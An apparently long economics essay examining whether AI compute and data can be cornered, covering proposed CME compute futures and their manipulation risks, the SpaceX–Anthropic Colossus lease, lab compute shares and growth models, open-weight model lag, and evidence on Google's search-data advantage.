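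Under the terms in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract represents one chip running non-stop for an average month, or 730 hours. At $2.64 an hour, it would be worth about $1,930. Suppose a neocloud sells a contract at $2.60 because it fears that rents will fall. If the index is at $2.20 when the contract expires, the neocloud receives 40 cents for each hour, or $292, which makes up for the lower rent on one of its chips. A speculator who owns no chips could make the same trade. CME planned to list contracts for each of the next 36 months.

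The CFTC has to review the contracts first. In August it published a long list of questions about them, and in November it extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading is unlikely to start before 2027. The regulator worries that rents are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the prediction market Kalshi was already offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

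### Can anyone squeeze a cash-settled contract?

Cash settlement looks like a good defence against a squeeze, because the seller pays the difference between the agreed price and the index and never has to deliver any chips. The people who had promised copper to Hamanaka had to find the copper or buy their way out of their contracts.

But Pirrong calls the belief that cash settlement prevents squeezes "chimerical". A trader who could profit by demanding delivery of a certain quantity can instead buy that quantity in the ordinary market, which raises the index by just as much. Cash settlement can even make things worse. If a contract allows delivery in several cities, the shorts will deliver wherever the goods are cheapest to obtain. If it settles in cash, the manipulator can choose to buy where supply is tightest.

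Suppose a trader holds 60,000 of CME's contracts. He rents 2,000 H100s for a month at $2.64 an hour each and leaves them idle, which costs him $3.9 million. If this raises the index by 10 cents, his contracts gain $4.4 million. Whether 2,000 chips could move the index that far depends on how many transactions it is based on.

A large cloud company could influence a compute price index relatively cheaply. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks what would stop a provider from changing its advertised price or moving chips away from the marketplaces that an index uses. Since companies negotiate most compute deals privately, the provider could rent those chips to a private customer rather than leave them idle.

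Futures could also give an owner a reason to withhold chips that it would otherwise rent out. If switching off five chips raised the rent by only 5 per cent, the company with 25 chips would lose $7 an hour. If it had also bought futures covering 60 chips, it would gain $7.50 an hour on them and come out ahead. Pirrong makes the same point about power companies, and adds that a company that has sold futures has the opposite incentive, since it gains when the price falls. Neoclouds would mostly be sellers, because they want protection against falling rents. A neocloud that had sold enough contracts would have a reason to oversupply the market with chips.

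Some indices are also vulnerable to false reporting because they rely on prices that companies report themselves. American energy traders abused this so often that the CFTC collected $445 million in settlements for false reporting and attempted manipulation between 2004 and 2009.

Position limits and careful data checks could reduce these risks. The CFTC's caution still seems reasonable, because a handful of companies own most of the chips and know far more about rental prices than the people they would trade against.

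### Why there is no single price

In September 2026, specialist clouds advertised an H100 for $2 to $3.50 an hour, while Microsoft and Amazon charged about $7. The chip was the same, but customers also pay for networking, storage, support and reliability. Location also matters, because a company whose data has to stay in Germany can't use a cheaper chip in Virginia.

Large customers rarely pay the advertised price. They negotiate quotes with providers, which makes it hard to shop around (Salmon, 2025, *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*). Providers benefit from this, so they have had little reason to help anyone publish a reliable price. The Ornn and Silicon Data indices can give quite different prices for the same chip on the same day. Researchers who need a figure sometimes calculate their own. *PocketRL* (2026) averaged quotes from four rental sites, using the median for one site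 so that a few very cheap offers would not distort the result.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes one solution, an hourly version of the H100-equivalent. But a newer chip might be three times as fast as an H100 at one job and five times as fast at another, so no single conversion rate would be right for both. Another solution comes from the company of Paul Milgrom, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on auctions. In the company's planned auctions, a customer could bid for B200s while also offering a little less for a larger number of H100 hours, and a computer would find the best overall allocation.

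These differences make futures less useful even to people who aren't trying to manipulate prices. Suppose a neocloud in Texas rents out B200s and sells B200 futures at $5 an hour. If local rents fall from $5 to $4 but the index falls only to $4.70, the futures offset 30 cents of its $1 loss.

### Betting against the owners

Without futures, a sceptic can bet against the companies that own the chips, but this is an imprecise way to bet on falling rents. For example, he could have sold CoreWeave's shares short before they fell in October 2026, or bought insurance against its default. CoreWeave has rented out most of its chips on contracts, so rents could halve without much immediate effect on its revenue. Its shares might also fall for unrelated reasons, such as higher interest rates. Shares in Microsoft or Google are even less suitable, because most of their profit comes from other businesses.

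A sceptic who bought default insurance at October's price would pay about 10 per cent of the insured amount each year. If the default came after six years, he would have paid about 60 per cent. If lenders recovered half their money, he would collect only 50 per cent, so he would lose money, much like the traders who bet against Hamanaka too early.

Even a successful bet would not put more chips on the market. The traders who sold copper short had to deliver it, so they had a reason to bring more copper to London. Somebody who shorts CoreWeave's shares or a cash-settled future does not have to supply any chips. Driving down the share price may even reduce supply by making it harder for CoreWeave to raise money for chips.

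Futures might also weaken dominant owners by making it cheaper for smaller companies to borrow. These companies pay high interest rates partly because lenders don't know what chips will earn in three years. If a borrower could lock in a rent in advance, lenders would take less risk. BCG, which advises companies in this market, estimates that a reliable futures market would save $116 billion in interest on $3.6 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030. That is only about 3 per cent of the investment, but a neocloud would probably benefit more than Microsoft, which can already borrow cheaply.

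### Colossus 1

In May 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis to Anthropic. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic is a rival of SpaceX in AI, as its chatbot, Claude, competes with xAI's Grok.

Anthropic badly needed the chips. It had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had been limiting customers' use of Claude at busy times. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

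Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents of compute. At April's rate of $2.64 an hour per H100, renting that much would cost about $580 million a month, less than half of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Anthropic's payment also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2, so the true premium is smaller than the gap between these figures, but Epoch AI thinks it may still be large.

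If SpaceX had kept Colossus 1 idle to hold Anthropic back, it would have given up a large part of that $15 billion a year. It is less clear that renting it out meant giving up anything SpaceX wanted to use. Its share prospectus said the deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity" (*Anthropic will pay xAI $1.25 billion per month for compute*, 2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX had also struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, so a famous customer was worth more to it than the rent. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the share sale was the main reason for the deal.

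The lease is therefore good evidence that an owner will rent spare chips to a competitor, but weak evidence that it would rent out chips it could use well itself. Later events somewhat strengthen the case that it would. SpaceX kept Colossus 2 for its own models at first, but by November Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, all AI companies, were using it too, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

### When an owner would refuse

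Suppose that renting some chips would let a competitor earn an extra $20 billion a year before paying $15 billion in rent. An owner with no other use for the chips gains by refusing only if more than $15 billion of that $20 billion would come out of the owner's own profits. Grok was a much smaller business than ChatGPT, so most of the customers that Anthropic might win with the extra chips would be new to AI or would come from OpenAI and Google. By refusing to rent to Anthropic, Musk would have given up rent to protect his other competitors.

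An owner that dominated the market for AI models would lose more from renting computing time to a competitor, so it would be more likely to refuse. However, refusing works only if the competitor can't get chips elsewhere. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic had signed deals for more compute with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Without Colossus 1, it would have kept growing, though more slowly for a while.

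Rent also matters less to an owner who thinks the first company to build a much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage. If an owner valued that advantage at $2 trillion and thought renting out its chips would reduce its chance of winning by one percentage point, it would expect to lose $20 billion by doing so. Some owners may also refuse to rent for personal or political reasons. Musk said nobody he met at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector", which suggests he might have turned the company down if somebody had.

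An owner can also rent out its chips now and take them back later. Either side could end the original Colossus agreement with 90 days' notice, and Musk said that the short term was SpaceX's idea. The larger agreements that Anthropic disclosed in October cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Either side can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion on longer-term compute in the year to September 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*), so it would struggle to replace SpaceX's chips in 90 days. SpaceX would lose its largest customer by ending the agreements, but if it had a better use for the chips, it could take them back when Anthropic most needed them.

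## OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers: does compute buy more compute?

Anthropic depends on SpaceX because it owns very few chips. Like OpenAI, it rents nearly all its compute from other companies, so dominance in compute could belong either to a company that owns the chips or to a lab that uses them.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, partly because it designs its own chips, and Meta had about a tenth.

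No public register shows who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's. It starts with the share of data-centre revenue that Nvidia says comes from its biggest customers, divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts' figures suggested that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia's chips during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent. The adjustment is sensible, but it means the estimates for single companies depend on judgements like this. The total for all five companies is more reliable because Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed something close to it.

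The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising since then. Nvidia's sales to other buyers grew much faster in 2026 than its sales to hyperscalers, although Google and Amazon were also adding their own chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025. The last column is based on the assumption that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

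| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the estimated 16 million then running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but nobody knows exactly how many were running. The 16 million estimate assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, Epoch AI puts the total at 12 million, and the labs' share rises to 51 per cent. So the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though perhaps close to half. Much of the rest went to smaller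 AI developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The memo is weak evidence because it came from a competitor, but a total of over a million H100-equivalents is plausible,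 since a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, already held about 470,000.

### The feedback loop

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes compute as a cumulative advantage. A company with more compute can build better models, which attract more customers, whose payments finance more compute. If this is right, dominance in compute would be self-reinforcing.

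Suppose that each unit of a firm's compute brings in revenue *r* a year, and the firm spends a proportion *ρ* of that revenue on more compute. It also raises an amount *f* from investors and lenders for every unit it has. A new unit costs *p*, and each year a proportion *δ* of the old units wears out or becomes obsolete. The firm's compute then grows at the rate:

*g* = (*ρr* + *f*)/*p* − *δ*

This equation does not include the amount of compute the firm already has. A firm with twice as much compute takes in twice as much money and buys twice as many new units, so it grows at the same rate. Compute buys more compute for every firm, so a large firm's share of the world total rises only if *g* exceeds the growth rate of the world's compute. Size raises *g* only if it lets the firm earn more from each unit, reinvest more of its revenue, raise more money per unit or pay less for new chips.

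Suppose a firm pays $30,000 for a unit of compute. Each unit earns $24,000 a year, of which the firm reinvests half, and the firm loses a fifth of its units each year. If it also raises $54,000 from investors for every unit it has, *g* is 2, so its compute triples in a year. If the world's compute also triples, the firm's share stays the same. To quadruple its compute, the firm would need another $30,000 for each unit it has, or a 31 per cent discount on new ones. Without investors, its compute would grow by only 20 per cent, and its share would fall by 60 per cent in a year.

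A lab that rents its compute pays for all of it again each year, so its *p* is the yearly rent and its *δ* is 1.

### Does size help?

There is little sign that the largest holders of compute earn the most from each unit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. But *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion in March 2026 and OpenAI's at $25 billion at the end of February. Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales of its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI had counted only a fifth. This favors Anthropic in the comparison, but such sales were only about a quarter of its revenue from running models in 2025, so they probably don't explain the whole difference in revenue per unit of compute. Compute alone also seems insufficient for success in frontier AI. Meta owned more compute than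 OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up, although it was using much of that compute to choose advertisements and posts.

Scarcity raises revenue per unit of compute for everyone who holds it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold.

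Revenue from a particular model also falls quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a typical model version's revenue falls by 67 to 78 per cent in its first year if the market grows as fast as developers' total revenue. At a 60 per cent profit margin, a version that cost $1 billion to develop would need annualised revenue of $2.6–3.1 billion by its fourth week to repay that cost. A lab that stopped developing new models would soon have much less money for compute. Business customers switch more slowly, and AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that labs will have to rely on this. It argues that competition will push the price of using models towards the cost of running them, so lasting profits would have to come from products that customers find hard to leave.

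The labs could not have grown so quickly on revenue alone. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025 but took in only $4.5 billion, of which it paid cloud companies $360 million as their share of sales. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice its annualized revenue in February. Outside finance therefore matters most, and it depends on investors' expectations. A lab that looks likely to win can raise more for each unit of compute it has, but the money can stop quickly if investors change their minds, as CoreWeave found in October 2026.

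Size helps most clearly with the price of chips. Hyperscalers pay Nvidia less than the average customer does, and large labs get discounts for renting over several years. But a very large buyer also pushes up the price of what it buys, as OpenAI and Anthropic probably did to chip rental prices in early 2026.

The rent a lab pays for compute is revenue for the cloud company. When Anthropic grows, some of the money it brings in pays for chips that Amazon and Google own, and Google can later use its chips to compete with Anthropic.

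### From 20 per cent to 80 per cent

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. To show where such growth could lead, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading labs have 20 per cent of the world's compute between them, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

| Years from now | Two labs' share | Growth of everyone else's compute that year |
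|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

At these growth rates, the labs' share doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80 per cent before the end of the fifth year. It would exceed 100 per cent after about 5.6 years, so either the labs' growth must slow or world production must grow faster.

Production cannot speed up for long at close to today's prices. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output and 3 per cent of America's. Hyperscalers alone spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter. Once the leading labs were using most of the world's compute, continued fourfold growth in their compute would require total investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment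 only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the size of today's American economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

However, this ceiling limits how fast dominant labs can grow but doesn't shrink their share. If the two labs reached 84 per cent, they could keep that share by growing only as fast as everyone else, whereas Secrétan had to buy more copper every month to keep his position.

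The example also combines two competing labs. If both use their revenue to bid for the same chips, neither gains on the other, and much of the money goes to Nvidia and the memory makers.

### How many labs is there room for?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give a different reason to expect concentration. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so a lab with more customers has a lower training cost per customer (economies of scale). The same model can also write code, edit documents and plan holidays, so a lab can spread the training cost across these markets, whereas a lab that serves only one has to recover the whole cost from it (economies of scope).

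Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier models roughly tripled every year. Suppose that customers pay labs $120 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and that keeping a model at the frontier costs $20 billion a year. There is room for six labs. If that cost triples while the market only doubles, there is room for four. Korinek and Vipra don't predict which will grow faster, but they think that in many digital markets, firms lost money for years in the hope of becoming dominant, most of them gave up, and the survivors raised their prices.

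Korinek and Vipra also find important differences between AI and markets such as social networks. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data can improve a model, though Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of progress.

The evidence since 2023 mostly points to competition. Products based on OpenAI's models had 69 per cent of the generative AI market at the end of that year. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until none makes a profit on an extra sale. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) also suggests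 that intense competition could last, partly because of open models.

More recent concentration figures depend on how one defines the market. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150, about what nine equal firms would produce. But Besanson reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 32, 25 and 20 per cent of the market for selling businesses access to models. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,049, above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Anthropic, the leader in that market, had only about 12 per cent of it in 2023, so no company has stayed ahead for long.

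xAI's rise is less encouraging than it seemed in 2024. Its wealthy owner could buy enough compute to build a strong model very quickly, but it still ended up renting much of that compute to Anthropic.

### Slowing a competitor down

A company that controls an input can also use it to hold back competitors that need it. Economists call this foreclosure. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" OpenAI while developing its own models.

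Besanson formally models a related case, in which a firm sells app makers access to its AI model and also sells its own app. The firm can give the app makers slower or less reliable service so that some of their customers switch to the firm's app, but the app makers may then move to another AI provider. Besanson shows that degrading the service is more attractive when the firm makes a large profit on its own app, and less attractive when it charges a lot for access or when the app makers can easily leave.

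Suppose the firm earns $50 million a year from selling access to a competitor, and giving that competitor worse service would add $30 million to the profit from the firm's own app. If the competitor responded by moving 40 per cent of its business elsewhere, the firm would lose $20 million in sales and come out $10 million ahead. If the competitor moved 80 per cent, the firm would lose $40 million and end up $10 million behind.

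The reasoning is sound, but Besanson's figures for real companies are unreliable. The paper reports that Google would have an incentive to create a service quality gap of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its own apps and everyone else's. But with the values the paper gives for Google, its formula cannot produce a gap above 0.09, whatever Google's market share. Besanson does say that the calibration is only illustrative, and that as of April 2026 there was no public evidence of Anthropic favouring its own coding product.

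The model also covers only one provider and leaves out the possibility that an owner refuses to rent chips to a rival lab. The evidence so far suggests that owners are not shutting rivals out. OpenAI has added Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave as suppliers, so Microsoft could no longer cut off its access to compute. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a competitor to Google's own models. A refusal would do much more damage if there were only one or two large owners.

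A lab can also keep its best model from competitors altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at cybersecurity, to about a dozen partners. Restricting such a model gives the lab and its partners an advantage nobody else can buy, though there are good safety reasons for doing it and Besanson accepts that it can benefit society. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that American antitrust law is unlikely to stop AI companies from degrading or denying service to their competitors.

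### How quickly others catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented chips. If such models stay close to the frontier, a lab with far more compute can charge high prices only for its newest models.

Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly from the three months and 7 points Epoch AI measured earlier. It is larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute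 put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months.

These comparisons leave out models that labs have not released, so the true gap is probably larger. A lead of a few months can also be valuable. If a model's revenue falls steadily by 75 per cent a year, it earns 37 per cent of its lifetime revenue in the first four months and 55 per cent in the first seven. A lab can therefore do well by staying slightly ahead, but it has to keep paying for the next model.

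Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large labs will eventually have little advantage. Better chips and algorithms help everyone, including developers whose budgets never grow, and each further increase in compute improves a model less. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the conclusion depends on how one measures a model's abilities. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote this later paper, so it partly corrects their own argument.

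By Fogelson and colleagues' figures, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose a small developer's model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. A large lab's model trained with 1,000 times as much compute would get about 3.5 per cent wrong, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Suppose better chips and algorithms later cut the small developer's error rate to 1 per cent, while the large lab now uses a million times as much compute as the small developer. The large lab's model would get 0.12 per cent wrong, so the gap would shrink to less than one point even though the ratio of their compute had grown a thousandfold.

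The two models are now almost equally good for someone who only wants answers to ordinary questions. But for someone who wants an AI to work for days without a mistake, the failure rate matters, and the small developer's model has gone from making three times as many errors as the large lab's to making eight times as many. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the performance gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without one, it normally closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

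So a lot depends on what customers will pay for. In 2026, demand grew especially fast for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks, which suggests that many customers care about the kind of reliability that keeps improving with compute.

Better algorithms may not help everyone equally either. Korinek and Vipra note that labs publish much less of their research than they did before ChatGPT. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms make small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models 2.5 times. Over three years, small models would become about 3 times as efficient and frontier models about 16 times.

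### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest case for a lasting lead is that labs now use AI to develop better AI. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with the best internal model can improve its next model faster than its competitors, and its lead may keep growing if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong this loop is. On Epoch AI's index, a model gains about one point when algorithms become 15 per cent more efficient. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 15 per cent more effort eventually produces 15 per cent more efficiency. If a model that is one point better makes research 15 per cent more productive, it leads to another one-point gain, and so on, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

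Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 per cent. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. That is useful, but it is only about five weeks of progress at the pace implied by the open-weight lag. At 12 per cent the total would be 5 points, and at 15 per cent it would grow without limit, so a fairly small increase from today's level could make the total gain much larger.

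The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which are not very reliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the exact numbers hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

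AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. If it writes code ten times as fast but people still have to choose the experiments, research can go only as fast as they choose them. A lab might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the things its customers pay for, in which case its revenue would grow more slowly than its research advances.

Experiments need a lot of compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. A shortage of chips for experiments would make runaway progress less likely, but it would favour the labs with the most chips. If two labs have equally good AI systems doing research, the lab with twice as much compute can run more of them and test more of their ideas. This is the clearest way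 a larger holder could earn more from each unit of compute than a smaller one.

A lab would still have to keep its methods and best models from its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have strong models and a great deal of compute, so they might reach the 15 per cent threshold within months of each other. But a lead of a few months would then matter more. A four-month lead is currently about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If progress became three times as fast, the same lead would be about 24 points, and a competitor short of chips could not wait several years for new factories.

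## Data: Google's search records and the market for training text

Anthropic and OpenAI can't use the same chip at the same time, but they can both train on the same encyclopedia at once. A lab that is short of data may therefore only need a copy of somebody else's, while a lab that is short of chips has to wait for somebody to build more. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that many firms can likewise use the same location histories, medical records and driving data at once. They think society may gain when firms do this, but that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a competitor would use it to overtake the firm.

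Nobody can corner data by buying it up, the way Secrétan tried to corner copper. A newspaper that sells a copy of its archive keeps the original and can sell another copy the next day. To control the archive, the buyer would need a contract that stopped the newspaper from selling to anyone else. Even then, rivals might use copies already in circulation or other newspapers' coverage of the same events.

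However, a company that controls valuable data is harder to dislodge than a trader who has cornered a market. It can store the data cheaply and use it without selling it, so it has no position to unwind, and a fall in the resale price can't trigger a margin call. If the data comes from its own customers, it can refuse to share it. Competitors then have to collect their own data, find a substitute or persuade a government to step in.

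### Clicks and rankings

Google's search records are the best-studied example. If most people who search for "jaguar top speed" skip the first two results and click on the third, a search engine can learn to move the third result up. Better results may attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. Google also records how long people hover over a link and how quickly they come back from a page that didn't help.

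Google's Navboost system stores a record of which search results people clicked on over the past 13 months. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect that much data, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google therefore collects this data about 16 times as fast as Bing.

Google got these records from its users' clicks rather than by buying them. It paid Apple, phone makers and others about $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Because Google paid for the route by which the data arrives, it is more like the potato traders who leased every railcar than like Secrétan. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through exclusive agreements of this kind.

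In theory, the loop in which users generate data, data improves results, and better results attract users could be strong enough to keep competitors out permanently. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a firm with more data can innovate more cheaply. Suppose an improvement costs a small search engine $30 million to develop and would earn it $50 million a year. If Google can copy the improvement within six months, the small firm earns only $25 million before it loses its advantage, so it doesn't develop the improvement. Google, knowing this, has less reason to improve its own product. In this model, dominance reinforces itself only if more data makes results much better.

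### How quickly the gains flatten

Klein and colleagues tested this in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They chose 5,000 queries and had Cliqz produce results for each one using the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1 per cent of its records to all of them. More than 500 people then rated the results for about a tenth of the queries, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

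For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare queries, the last two rows of this table, made up 74 per cent of searches.

| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches a week | Share of all searches |
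|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The experiment may exaggerate how much Cliqz would have gained from slightly more data on rare queries. To simulate having 90 per cent of the records, the researchers multiplied each click count by 0.9 and rounded down. A page with a single click therefore went to zero, as if Cliqz had lost all its data about that page. But the experiment understates the value of data in one respect, because Cliqz kept an algorithm it had tuned on its full records.

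Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied a much larger search engine, Bing. They followed 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year, and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. People may click less on a news story once they have heard about it, so the researchers counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. They fitted this curve:

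*r* = *α* + *β* × (*n*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

Here *r* is the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result, *n* is the number of earlier searches for the same query, and *α* sets the starting level. The estimates are 0.0056 for *β* and about 0.95 for *θ*. If *θ* were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic, and every doubling of *n* would raise *r* by the same amount.

They estimate that going from 100 to 200 searches raises the click rate by about 0.5 percentage points, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by about 0.65. The second increase takes 100 times as many searches, so each additional search adds nearly 80 times less. Giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its average click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

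The curve is based only on new queries, so it may not hold for all searches, but other studies give broadly similar results. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) used records from two major search engines. According to Allcott and colleagues, it found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches added about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that Yahoo learned faster from its users as a group when it knew more about each user. Google knows a great deal about individual users, so counting searches alone may understate its advantage.

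These findings can be reconciled because returns to data diminish for every search engine, but a newcomer still gains more from additional data than Bing does. A query that Cliqz sees once a week may reach Google many times a day. Diminishing returns therefore limit Google's lead over Bing much more than its lead over a company that is just starting.

### Would users notice?

A rival's better results weaken Google only if people switch to the rival. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent accepted, and a third of those people kept using Bing after the payments ended. Many of them said it was better than they had expected.

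For some of the people who took the $10, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the best ones at the bottom of the page. These users rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The true drop might have been as large as 9 points.

The researchers then used these responses to predict Google's share of American desktop search, counting only Google and Bing, under several policies:

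| Policy | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | 87.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the default permanently | 50.0% |

Sharing Google's search data with Bing has almost no effect on its own, because it improves Bing only slightly and most Google users never find out. Making Bing the permanent default has a large effect, but it leaves many people with a search engine they dislike and don't get round to changing.

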